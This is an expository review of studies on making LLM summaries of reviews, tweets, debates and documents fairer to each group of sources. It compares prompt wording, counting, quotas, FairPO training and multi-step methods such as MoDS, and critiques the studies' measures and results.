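Asking for balance in a single prompt usually changes a summary's fairness scores only a little, and sometimes makes them worse. More specific instructions work somewhat better than a general request to be fair, but they require the user to know more about the sources.

| Instruction | What the user must know |
|---|---|
| "Be fair", "You are an unbiased person" or "Let's think step by step" | Nothing |
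| Give all speakers equal attention | Nothing, if the transcript names the speakers |
| Count the positive and negative reviews, then summarise | Which groups matter |
| Six of these eight reviews are positive; reflect that | How many sources each group has |
| Take three sentences from each group | Which group each source belongs to |

These instructions also involve different kinds of fairness. Asking for equal attention applies the equal-share standard, and asking the model to reflect the counts applies the proportional standard. "Be fair" leaves the choice to the model. A summary can therefore be what the prompt's writer wanted and still score badly on a measure based on a different standard.

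### Vague requests

Huang and colleagues, who developed the REFER prompts, tested several of these instructions on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews. A third of the sets were evenly split between positive and negative reviews, a third were 75% positive and a third were 75% negative. Five models summarised every set, first with a plain prompt and then with instructions added. The table shows the percentage of unfair summaries (BUR), measured with BARTScore.

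| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.6 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.2 |
| "Be fair with your output" | 56.6 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 59.3 | 58.2 |
| "You are an unbiased person" | 57.3 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 57.4 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 58.2 |
| Count first | 58.8 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 62.2 | 59.7 |
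| "Be fair" and count first | 56.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 56.7 |
| "Unbiased person" and count first | 56.3 | 53.3 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| "Step by step" and count first | 56.7 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 55.6 |

The three vague additions had little effect on BUR. In 14 of the 15 combinations of prompt and model, it changed by at most about one percentage point, or roughly nine summaries out of 900. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which did two points worse when told to be fair.

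A longer warning did no better. Alessa and colleagues told models to summarise without bias, cover every part of the text and leave its sentiment unchanged. With Llama 3 8B, the share of Amazon reviews whose sentiment changed in the summary rose from 14.5% to 15.2%. For broadcast interviews, it fell from 21.9% to 21.0%. Each collection had 1,000 texts, so the differences amount to seven and nine summaries.

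Given the same warning, the model leaned on the opening of a review in 22.9% of summaries, up from 7.0% without it, although the summaries also became more similar to the reviews as a whole. Part of the rise could come from the measure's arbitrary threshold. Still, the warning had no clear benefit on these reviews.

This was one of 18 remedies that Alessa and colleagues tried. Some were for fact-checking, not summaries, and others changed how the model picks its words. One of these, which made negative words less likely, had the lowest rate of changed sentiment on the reviews, 13.6%. That is an improvement of less than a percentage point, and the method could easily suppress complaints when a model summarises several buyers' reviews together. Shuffling the sentences raised the rate to 21.2%. All five remedies that the researchers highlight for this model and these reviews made the model rely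 more on the opening. They conclude that each method involves trade-offs, though they tested none on several sources at once.

### Equal attention for every speaker

Cunningham and colleagues tried a more specific request in their study of the European Parliament. They told the models: "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary." This instruction did not significantly change the effect of speaking order.

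It did make GPT-5's summaries less faithful to what individual speakers had said. Putting the published coefficients for this prompt into the researchers' curve gives these expected scores:

| GPT-5 | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Equal attention | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Phi-4's scores also fell, by much less. For the other three models, the change in the overall level of the scores was not significant.

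Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the drop. GPT-5 may have followed the instruction by giving every speaker an equally brief summary. The debates averaged about 25 speeches, and one short sentence per speaker can't include much of anyone's argument. The score compares what the summary attributes to a speaker with the whole speech, so a brief mention scores poorly. Comparing the lengths of the summaries with and without the instruction would help test this explanation.

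### Counting the opinions first

People often reason better about "20 out of 100" than about "20%" or "a probability of 0.2". Huang and colleagues wondered whether the same was true of language models, which learn from human writing. In their REFER prompt, they ask the model to work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then write a "balanced summary that accurately reflects the frequency of these opinions".

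Their main table gives each result as a change from the same prompt without counting. Its caption describes a plus sign as an improvement, which must be a mistake, because lower scores are fairer on every measure they use and the before-and-after scores in the appendix show that a minus sign marks the improvement. For example, the main table gives a change of −0.54 in second-order fairness for Llama 3.1 70B on the political tweets, with step-by-step reasoning. In the appendix, this model's scores improve by 6.6% and 6.1% on the two uneven mixtures, which works out to a drop of about the same size. The table of reviews above uses the corrected signs.

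The counting instruction alone gave slightly worse results for four of the five models, but adding it to one of the vague instructions lowered BUR in 14 of 15 cases. The best combination for most models was counting with step-by-step reasoning, which reduced BUR by 0.5 to 3.2 points compared with the plain prompt.

Huang and colleagues argue that counting works best when the model also reasons carefully. This could explain the step-by-step results, but counting also helped when combined with "You are an unbiased person", which doesn't ask for any reasoning. Oddly, neither the persona nor the counting did much alone, but the two together lowered BUR for every model. The combined prompts may have changed something else, such as the length or layout of the summaries. Until somebody explains the pattern, it is risky to assume it holds for another model or a slightly different wording.

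The improvement would also look small to a reader. When three-quarters of the reviews were on one side, GPT-4o's second-order fairness score fell from about 0.12 to 0.11. With two groups, that score is half the gap between the majority's share of the reviews and its estimated share of the summary, so the majority's share of the summary rose from about 51% to 53%, still well short of 75%. BARTScore may be too insensitive to detect a larger change, but in that case its scores aren't evidence that the prompt works well.

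On the election tweets, BUR stayed close to two-thirds whatever the prompt, which is the value it would have if every summary were split 50/50. The classifier that labels each sentence as Democratic or Republican did detect some changes, the largest for Llama 3.1 70B with counting alone. On the mostly Republican sets, that model's gap between input and summary fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The share of its summaries labelled Democratic therefore fell from about 87% to 79%, although Democrats had written only 25% of the tweets. On the same sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap widened slightly when the researchers added counting to step-by-step reasoning.

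Huang and colleagues found that REFER worked less well with the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. They illustrate why with reviews of a water filter. The 8B model did not count the reviews as asked and began, "Overall, this product has mixed reviews." Llama 3.1 70B began, "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative." They excluded the 8B model from their significance tests because of its poor results. For the other models, they report that counting significantly improved results when combined with the vague instructions, especially on uneven inputs.

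The 70B model's opening sentence may be the most useful thing about REFER. It gives the reader the split of opinion directly, which earns no credit on the share-based measures. It helps only if the count is right, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often it was. Counting is easy with eight reviews but would be harder with several hundred.

### Giving the model the true numbers

If the model's own count might be wrong, the user can supply the correct one. Huang and colleagues also told the model how many of the reviews or tweets belonged to each group and asked for a balanced summary that reflected the distribution. This was the fairest prompt they tested, by both second-order fairness and the classifier. They treat it as an upper limit on what prompting can achieve, because ordinary users don't have these counts.

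That is true of tweets, but less so of reviews. A shopping site has each buyer's star rating and could easily put the totals in its prompt. The prompt's wording could also be clearer. If six of eight reviews are positive, "balanced" could mean half praise and half complaints, while "reflecting the distribution" means three-quarters praise. REFER and the version with true counts both use the two phrases together, so a model that gives each side equal space is following part of its instructions. A prompt without the word "balanced" might do better than the supposed upper limit.

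Zhang and colleagues avoided that ambiguity. Their published prompt is much more specific than the "definition of fairness" they describe adding. For the Claritin tweets, they tell the model what percentage were written by men and by women, and that the tweets are in random order. They then ask for men's tweets to take up the same percentage of the summary's length as they do of the tweets supplied. The table shows the effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, measured by word matching.

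| Collection | BUR, before and after | UER, before and after | Second-order fairness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin tweets | 51.11 → 47.48 | 7.53 → 7.18 | 0.17 → 0.98 |
| Yelp reviews | 21.80 → 21.73 | 3.01 → 2.98 | 1.25 → 1.27 |
| Election tweets | 72.67 → 67.04 | 5.00 → 4.35 | 0.54 → 1.03 |

Zhang and colleagues call the improvement significant. About 76 more summaries out of 1,350 passed the test for the election tweets, and about 49 more passed for the Claritin tweets. For Yelp, the difference was one summary in 1,500.

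Second-order fairness got worse on all three collections, most of all on the Claritin tweets. When there are two groups, their average shortfalls equal UER plus and minus the second-order score. For men and women in the Claritin tweets, the shortfalls were 7.70 and 7.36 points before the change and 8.16 and 6.20 after it, though the scores don't identify which gender had which shortfall. One gender's shortfall therefore shrank while the other's grew larger than either had been before, even though UER improved.

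This prompt seems likely to cause trouble because the model wasn't told who wrote each tweet. It was told, for instance, that men had written 20% of them, but it had to guess which ones. It may have relied on stereotypes about how men and women write, or it may have changed the summary in some other way without using the percentage. The task is easier for Yelp, where a review's wording usually reveals its sentiment, but Yelp had the smallest improvement.

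In one example that the researchers give of a successful correction, the extra instruction made a summary of Claritin tweets less useful to a reader who wanted to know whether the drug worked. In one of the tweets, a woman wrote that she still felt awful after taking two Claritin, five aspirins and a bag of cough drops. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ordinary summary called opinions mixed and mentioned negative experiences. The extra instruction changed the BUR result from unfair to fair, but the new summary dropped the negative experiences and concluded that Claritin was effective.

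The instruction had a different effect on Llama 2 13B. It improved BUR on the Claritin tweets, from 47.04 to 45.26, but worsened it on Yelp, from 21.80 to 23.13, and on the election tweets, from 60.07 to 68.44. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model was bad at following instructions. Some of its summaries included sentences about how fair the summary would be, which take up space without representing anyone's views.

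Human raters also checked 20 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Claritin summaries for each version of the prompt. Asking for balance left the rate of factual errors at 40% and hardly affected readability, but coherence fell from 4.3 to 3.8 out of 5.

### Length and randomness

Zhang and colleagues tested two other changes that require no knowledge of the groups. One was to ask for a particular number of sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of the Claritin tweets were fairest with three sentences, less fair with five or when the model chose the length, and least fair with one.

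A single sentence has little room for both groups, so its poor result isn't surprising. Why five sentences did worse than three is less clear. Raters gave the five-sentence summaries only 2.9 out of 5 for readability, compared with 4.6 for the three-sentence ones, so the model may have been padding them. The three-sentence summaries may also be less accurate than those with no set length. Raters found factual errors in 11 of the 20 three-sentence summaries and 8 of the 20 with no set length, but that is a difference of only three summaries.

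Three-sentence summaries worked for short tweets from two groups, but there is no reason to expect that length to suit a debate with ten speakers. It might be better to try several lengths on one's own material.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 0 to 1. (This is separate from the temperature in the softmax formula, which is part of the measure.) BUR and UER fell as the temperature rose, which they attribute to more diverse output. They also warn that the text becomes harder to read, and coherence dropped from 4.3 at a temperature of 0 to 3.7 at 1. Because BUR and UER were calculated by matching words, more varied wording might have changed them even where the summary covered the same points.

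Most chatbot users never see this setting. Randomness also seems a poor way to protect a minority view, since a view included in one summary may be left out of the next.

### Setting a quota and checking it

A program can check whether the model followed an instruction to be balanced and ask again if it didn't. Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal (2024) built such a system, FairGPT, in *Fair Summarization*. It uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to select existing sentences rather than write new ones, so the program can trace each sentence to its source.

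They tested it on the same collection of tweets in three dialects that Olabisi and Agrawal used to study the effect of order. Each input had 60 tweets on one topic, 30 from each of two dialect groups, and the model had to pick six. The process works as follows:

1. A program labels every tweet with its group.
2. The prompt tells GPT-3.5 Turbo to choose three sentences from each group.
3. The model sometimes copies only part of a tweet, so the program looks for the tweet that shares the longest sequence of text with each chosen sentence, and puts the full tweet in the summary.
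4. The program checks that at least half of each chosen sentence matches its tweet, and that both groups have the same number.
5. If either check fails, the program asks the model again.

Over 75 summaries, the program needed 1.6 repetitions on average and at most ten. So GPT-3.5 Turbo's first answer was often unusable, even with a label on every tweet and an exact quota, because the numbers were wrong or the text didn't match.

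FairGPT's finished summaries are perfectly fair by the researchers' measure, which compares the number of tweets from each group, because the program rejects any summary that isn't. Picking three tweets at random from each group, a method Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues include for comparison, would score just as well. The fairness score therefore matters less than whether the quota makes the summaries worse in other ways. The researchers report that FairGPT's summaries remained competitive in quality with those of other systems.

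A quota ensures that each group of authors is included, but it doesn't ensure a range of opinions. In the published example about Chicago, the chosen tweets include a joke about the White Castle restaurants, a fan's delight at a Bulls win and a football supporter's divided loyalties. Three tweets from each dialect group may be a reasonable sample of who was talking. But with product reviews, three complaints could all be about the same fault and still meet the quota.

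The method is also hard to extend to rewritten summaries, because a program can't simply trace each sentence to one source. And somebody has to label every source. Star ratings can serve as labels for reviews, but a person who pastes 60 posts into a chatbot has no labels for the authors' dialect, gender or politics.

### A prompt against retraining

In the fullest comparison of the two approaches, Li and colleagues tested a prompt against FairPO, their version of preference training. Following Zhang and colleagues, the prompt tells the model how the sources divide into groups.

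To make a training pair for FairPO, the model first summarises a full set of sources. A program measures coverage and finds the groups that the summary favours most and least. It then removes a tenth of the sources, all from the most favoured group, and has the model write a new summary. It repeats this with the least favoured group. Of these three summaries of nearly the same material, the program keeps the one with the best Equal Coverage score as the good example and the one with the worst as the bad example. Training makes the good example more probable and the bad one less probable.

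If every pair counted equally, the model could learn to write more even summaries and still lean slightly to the same side each time. FairPO therefore gives a good example more weight if it helps to correct the model's recent tilt. For each group, the weight is

w = 2 / (1 + (O/U)^(C/τ))

Here O and U measure how strongly recent summaries have over-represented and under-represented the group. C is positive if this summary over-represents the group and negative if it under-represents it. A larger τ keeps the weights closer to 1. Suppose negative reviews have recently been under-represented twice as strongly as over-represented, so that O/U is 1/2. A good example that over-represents them, with C/τ = 1, gets a weight of 2/(1 + 1/2), or about 1.33. One that under-represents them, with C/τ = −1, gets 2/(1 + 2), or about 0.67. The program averages these weights over the groups. For bad examples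 it swaps O and U, so that the model learns most from those that would worsen the imbalance.

Li and colleagues trained three small models, each on 1,000 sets of Amazon reviews, political tweets, or tweets for and against a target, and tested them on 300 other sets of the same kind. They repeated this with three different divisions of the data. The table gives averages over the three collections. The fairness scores are in percentage points, so 5.14 equals 0.0514 on the earlier benchmark's scale.

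| Model and method | Equal Coverage | Coverage Parity | Fluency | Relevance | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.14 | 1.30 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 4.80 | 0.79 | −15 | −19 | −24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FairPO | 4.53 | 0.50 | +6 | +3 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 5.12 | 1.57 | – | – | – |
| Mistral 7B, prompt | 4.68 | 0.88 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Mistral 7B, FairPO | 4.04 | 0.43 | +2 | +5 | +9 |
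| Gemma 2 9B, original | 5.11 | 1.35 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompt | 4.78 | 0.65 | −43 | −51 | −51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FairPO | 4.15 | 0.46 | +11 | +16 | +9 |

The last three columns come from Prometheus 2, a language model acting as a judge, which compared each new summary with the original model's. They show how often the new summary won minus how often it lost, in percentage points. Li and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and counted only consistent verdicts.

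The prompt improved both fairness scores for all three models. On Equal Coverage, which scores summaries one at a time, it achieved between a third and just over half of the improvement from retraining with FairPO. On Coverage Parity, which measures a consistent tilt across summaries, it achieved about three-fifths to four-fifths. The prompt beat FairPO on Coverage Parity in four of the six comparisons on the two collections of tweets, but FairPO was far ahead on the Amazon reviews. For Llama 3.1, for example, FairPO cut Coverage Parity on the reviews from 1.89 to 0.42, while the prompt cut it only to 1.64.

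This result is more favourable to prompting than the others, even though the comparison is probably biased against the prompt. The prompt asks for the proportional standard, but Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity measure something else. FairPO also trains the model on the same score used in the comparison. A test on BUR, or with human judges, might narrow the gap. Li and colleagues had human judges compare FairPO with a standard form of preference training, but not with the prompt. The judges rated FairPO's summary fairer in 18 of 30 pairs and the other method's in 9.

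The loss of quality is a stronger argument against the prompt, at least for Gemma 2. The judge preferred the original summary so often that something must have changed in the text, though Li and colleagues don't publish examples. Llama 2 tended to write about its own fairness. If Gemma 2 did the same, filling its 50 words with percentages and remarks about balance, it would have had less room for the products. But the judge is a small model, and a similar one agreed with readers no better than chance in the *Information Satisfaction* study. Zhang and colleagues' human raters found a smaller loss with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and only in coherence. The loss also depends on the model, since Mistral 7B's summaries hardly got worse.

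FairPO also needs group labels, but only for training, so a user of the trained model can type an ordinary request without knowing how the sources divide into groups. This suits a shopping site, which has star ratings for its reviews and can retrain an open model. It doesn't help someone using a company's chatbot, who can change the prompt but not the model. Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of material each time, and leave open whether one model could learn to be fair to reviews, tweets and other sources at once.

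## Does splitting the task into several prompts help more?

Splitting the task can help more than rewording a single prompt, especially if the model first handles each source separately. In the European Parliament study, telling the model to give all speakers equal attention did not change the effect of speaking order, but a method with two rounds of merging greatly reduced it. The evidence is weaker for methods that divide the work in other ways.

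When a model reads 25 speeches in one prompt, it must work out what each one says, choose what to include and write the summary all at once. If it overlooks a speech, no later step will restore it. When each speech has its own prompt, neither the other speeches nor its place in the debate can affect how the model reads it. But the model still has to combine the results, and it can favour some speeches over others at that step.

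### A note for every speech

Cunningham and colleagues begin by having the model fill in a form for each speech. The form has a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, the argument, any proposal, and two or three quotations. Its main categories come from research on how legislators bargain. The researchers then tested two ways of combining the forms:

- **One round:** the model reads all the forms and writes the summary.
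- **Two rounds:** the model first writes four separate summaries, covering all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals. It then combines these four into the final summary.

A debate of 25 speeches therefore takes 26 model calls with one round and 30 with two, while an ordinary summary takes one. The table shows the expected scores, calculated from the published coefficients, for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate.

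| Model | Single prompt | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

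Two rounds made the scores more even for all five models. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap between the first speaker and a middle speaker shrank from 28 points to 12. For Phi-4 and Gemma 3, speaking order hardly mattered any more.

One round of merging was much less reliable. It did not significantly change the order effect in the two Claude models, and it made Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favour the last speakers far more strongly. This is probably because the forms were still in speaking order, so a model that favours the end of a long text could also favour the last forms. Sorting the material by theme may have broken this pattern. Shuffling the forms before a single round of merging would test this explanation.

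Scores can become more even without the summary representing people better. With two rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for the first speaker fell by 9 points, while its score for a middle speaker rose by only 3. GPT-5 did better with one round than with two at all three positions in the table. Even with a single prompt, it represented middle speakers better than any other model did with two rounds.

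The scoring may also favour summaries built from the forms, because it looks for the same categories that the forms use. This wouldn't obviously make early and late speakers more equal, though.

Gaps between languages and parties remained. Cunningham and colleagues had thought the method might help speakers of less common languages, because the model would translate and condense one speech at a time. They found no clear benefit with the Claude models, except for moderately common languages with Haiku 4.5. The advantage for left-of-centre parties also persisted. Separate prompts stop speeches from competing with one another, but they don't help if the model writes a poorer note for some speakers.

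### Do the steps have to follow the material?

An earlier test of stepwise summarising was much less encouraging. Ravaut and colleagues collected 225 long texts whose important content began at least 1,200 words in. They cut each text into blocks of about 1,500 words and tried two methods. In the first, the model summarised every block and then summarised the summaries. In the second, it updated a running summary after each block.

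Both methods helped with scientific papers but seemed to make summaries worse in the other domains, which included government reports, television scripts and sets of news articles. The effect also depended on the model. Mistral 7B improved significantly overall, but GPT-3.5 did better with a single prompt that asked it to pay attention to the middle.

Ravaut and colleagues suggest that scientific papers did well because they are already divided into sections. Cunningham and colleagues build on this to reply that stepwise summarising works when the steps follow meaningful divisions in the material. A speech is one person's complete contribution, whereas a 1,500-word block may end halfway through an article or contain parts of two.

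This explanation is plausible, but the Parliament study doesn't test it directly, because its method differs from Ravaut and colleagues' in several ways, including the forms, the sorting by theme and the newer models. A direct test would be to summarise the same debates in arbitrary blocks.

The two studies also measure different things. Ravaut and colleagues scored how closely each summary resembled a reference summary, not how evenly it represented its sources. A stepwise summary could represent its sources more evenly and still score worse, particularly if the reference summary gives some sources more weight than others.

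### A model "speaker" for every document

MoDS, the system that Balepur and colleagues built for yes-or-no questions, is modelled on a panel discussion. Each document has its own "speaker", which is a model call that sees only passages from that document. Another call acts as the moderator. The process has four steps:

1. A search program finds the three passages in each document that are most relevant to the question. A model uses them to plan the topics of the summary.
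2. For each topic, the moderator picks the documents that have something to say and writes a question for each. On law school jobs, for example, it might ask one document about market trends and another about graduates of elite universities.
3. Each speaker gets the three passages that best match its question and lists the points for "yes" and "no". These go into an outline, along with the number of the document.
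4. A model writes one paragraph per topic from the outline, citing the documents.

Balepur and colleagues measured coverage as the percentage of documents that a summary cites. For balance, they used the share of cited documents on each side, q, and calculated how far it was from an even split:

D = q(yes) × ln(q(yes) / 0.5) + q(no) × ln(q(no) / 0.5)

A score of 0 means that half of the cited documents support each side, and a paragraph that cites only one side scores about 0.69. The table shows results for 183 questions from Debatepedia, an online collection of debates, with about ten documents per question. Every method used a GPT-4 model from November 2023 to write three paragraphs of three sentences each.

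| Method | Documents cited, whole summary | Imbalance, whole summary | Documents cited, per paragraph | Imbalance, per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 0.21 | 28% | 0.43 |
| Running summary, refined by topic | 62% | 0.24 | 47% | 0.31 |
| Summarise each document, then merge | 79% | 0.09 | 36% | 0.30 |
| MoDS, one topic at a time | 87% | 0.07 | 61% | 0.13 |

Summarising each document separately and merging the results gave most of the improvement in the balance of the whole summary. MoDS's more elaborate design mainly improved balance within paragraphs. The running summary also handled one document at a time, but it was no more balanced overall than the single prompt.

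The best evidence for separate prompts comes from a test in which Balepur and colleagues removed the individual speakers and put the selected passages from all the documents into one prompt. On the Debatepedia questions, the average outline topic then drew on 46% of the documents instead of 78%, while the number of points per document fell only from 3.4 to 3.3. So with a single prompt, the model mostly left out whole documents instead of saying less about each one.

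The balance scores need more caution because they partly depend on coverage. A paragraph that cites one document is bound to be one-sided, and a paragraph that cites three can easily be one-sided by chance. The scores also use a single label for each document, so if a summary cites a mostly favourable document for a criticism it contains, the citation still counts as "yes".

Readers' ratings support the main result, though the advantage over simple merging varied. Balepur and colleagues recruited 76 people in the United States to rate balance from 1 to 5. For paragraphs on the Debatepedia questions, MoDS averaged 3.8, simple merging 3.1 and the single prompt 2.8. On a second set of questions, taken from web searches, MoDS averaged 3.9, simple merging scored almost the same, and the single prompt averaged 2.7. Readers found the output of MoDS about as easy to read as that of the other methods.

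### Merging opinions outside the model

A program can also combine the opinions before a model writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on critics' reviews of 914 films, averaging 94 short reviews per film. Qwen2.5 72B first recorded each critic's opinion of seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. It scored each opinion from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the program ignored aspects that a critic didn't mention.

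The program then considered every possible set of good or bad verdicts on the seven aspects, 128 in all, and chose the set that disagreed least with the critics. For a set of verdicts w, where each wⱼ is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the total disagreement is

D(w) = Σ over critics c Σ over aspects j |wⱼ − cⱼ|

where cⱼ is critic c's score for aspect j. Finally, a model turned each verdict into a sentence and combined the sentences into a summary.

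GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10. The table compares this method with giving the same model all the reviews in one prompt. "Contrast" means how clearly the summary reported disagreements between critics.

| Model | Coverage: one prompt | Coverage: merged opinions | Contrast: one prompt | Contrast: merged opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
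| Qwen3 4B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

The two Llama models improved a lot, the Qwen models stayed about the same, and GPT-5 became worse at reporting disagreement. Model size alone doesn't explain this, since with a single prompt Qwen3 4B did as well as GPT-5. The Llama models sometimes failed to produce a summary. In the published example, they responded to the reviews with code or instructions for writing it.

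Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that explicit merging can make up for a weaker model. But all the systems used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to read the reviews, so the result shows that a small model can write an acceptable summary after a much larger one has read them.

More seriously, the merging step discards most of the disagreement. Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting, but with this formula the two are almost the same. The total is a sum of separate terms for each aspect, so the program can choose each verdict independently. Suppose 60 critics like a film's pacing and 40 dislike it. Calling the pacing good disagrees with 40 critics and calling it bad disagrees with 60, so the program chooses "good"; only an exact tie would produce anything in between. The model that writes the summary then receives the same verdict as if all 100 critics had liked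 the pacing.

This may explain GPT-5's lower contrast score, because its input no longer showed that the critics disagreed. It's less clear why the other models scored well, but the judge may have given them credit for contrasts between aspects. For the film *The Words*, the merged summaries praise the performances and criticise the plot, but don't show whether critics disagreed about either. A simple improvement would be to give the writing model the number of critics on each side, which the program can already work out.

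### Splitting by side, event or role

*AutoJourn* summarises each side separately. For each topic in an online discussion, GPT-4o lists reasons to agree and reasons to disagree, summarises each list, and then merges the two summaries with an instruction to represent both equally. Keeping the sides apart should protect the smaller one until the merge. However, the published prompts instruct the model to generate opinions about a statement, so some of them may not come from the discussion. The evaluation measures how much the opinions differ from one another but doesn't check whether anyone in the discussion held them.

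AutoJourn also reports no measure of how balanced its summaries are. Its scores from the writing tool Grammarly were 90 for the "agree" summaries, 94 for the "disagree" summaries, 86 for the merged ones, and 88 for the two summaries placed one after the other. Keeping the two summaries separate may be better for many readers, because merging them can lose content.

News articles can also be compared event by event. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, ask GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to map the events in three articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, before writing a neutral summary. The map shows how events are related, which ones several articles report, and where an article makes a moral judgement. In one example, all three articles report that a court refused to reinstate President Trump's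 travel ban, but only the left-leaning one adds that he was challenging the constitutional checks on his power.

The map reduced GPT-4's polarisation score, a measure of politically slanted content, from 76 to 32, and GPT-4's summaries used less emotional language. GPT-3.5's score fell from 77 to 32, but showing it one example of a neutral summary, without the map, reduced the score to 44, about three-quarters of the full improvement. Lei and Huang collected human ratings for the models they trained with the map, but not for the prompted GPT versions.

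Lei and Huang's goal also differs from fair representation, because a summary can become more neutral by omitting whatever only one side reports. In the travel ban example, a trained Llama 2 model dropped the remark about constitutional checks once it had the map. Lei and Huang count this as an improvement, though it would be an omission under a standard that requires every view to appear.

In the multi-agent version of REFER, one model call writes the summary, a second counts the opinions, a third checks the summary against the counts, and a fourth edits it. On Amazon reviews, Huang and colleagues found that this did worse than a single prompt that combined counting with step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-4o, 54.6% of the multi-agent summaries were unfair by BUR, about two percentage points more than with the single prompt. The single prompt also did better with the other four models, though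 only by 0.1 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The agents did better on election tweets. With four of the five models, their summaries were closer to the input's political mix than the single prompt's, as measured by the classifier. Huang and colleagues suggest that counting works best within a single line of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the summarising agent still reads all the reviews or tweets in one prompt. The extra agents check its work, but they don't stop sources from competing for its attention when it writes the first draft.

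### What the extra steps cost

With ten documents and three topics, MoDS needs roughly 30 model calls. Each call includes only a few passages, so the cost doesn't rise thirtyfold. Balepur and colleagues found that MoDS cost about as much as simple merging when there were few topics, and less than the running summary refined by topic. MoDS takes longer, although the speakers could run in parallel.

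Extra steps also create more chances for mistakes. If three successive steps each preserve 90% of a source's points, only about 73% remain at the end. In a check on ten sets of documents, about one in five of the "yes" and "no" labels in MoDS's outlines was wrong. One outline lists General Motors' choice of lead-acid batteries for their durability as a reason why electric cars are beneficial. A later step that sees only the outline cannot detect such an error.

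The last step can also undo some of the balance that the earlier ones achieved. On the Debatepedia questions, the average topic in MoDS's outline drew on 78% of the documents, but the finished paragraph cited only 61%. When the model wrote all the paragraphs from the full outline in one prompt, the figure fell to 55%. Some loss is reasonable in a three-sentence paragraph, but the final text needs checking even when the outline is balanced.

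Bringing the original text back at every merge can limit these losses. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) does this for long documents, either by adding relevant passages to the intermediate summaries or by replacing the summaries with those passages. The model can then check a doubtful claim in a summary against the original wording. With many sources, though, somebody still has to choose whose passages to bring back, and a choice that favours one side would make the summary unbalanced again.
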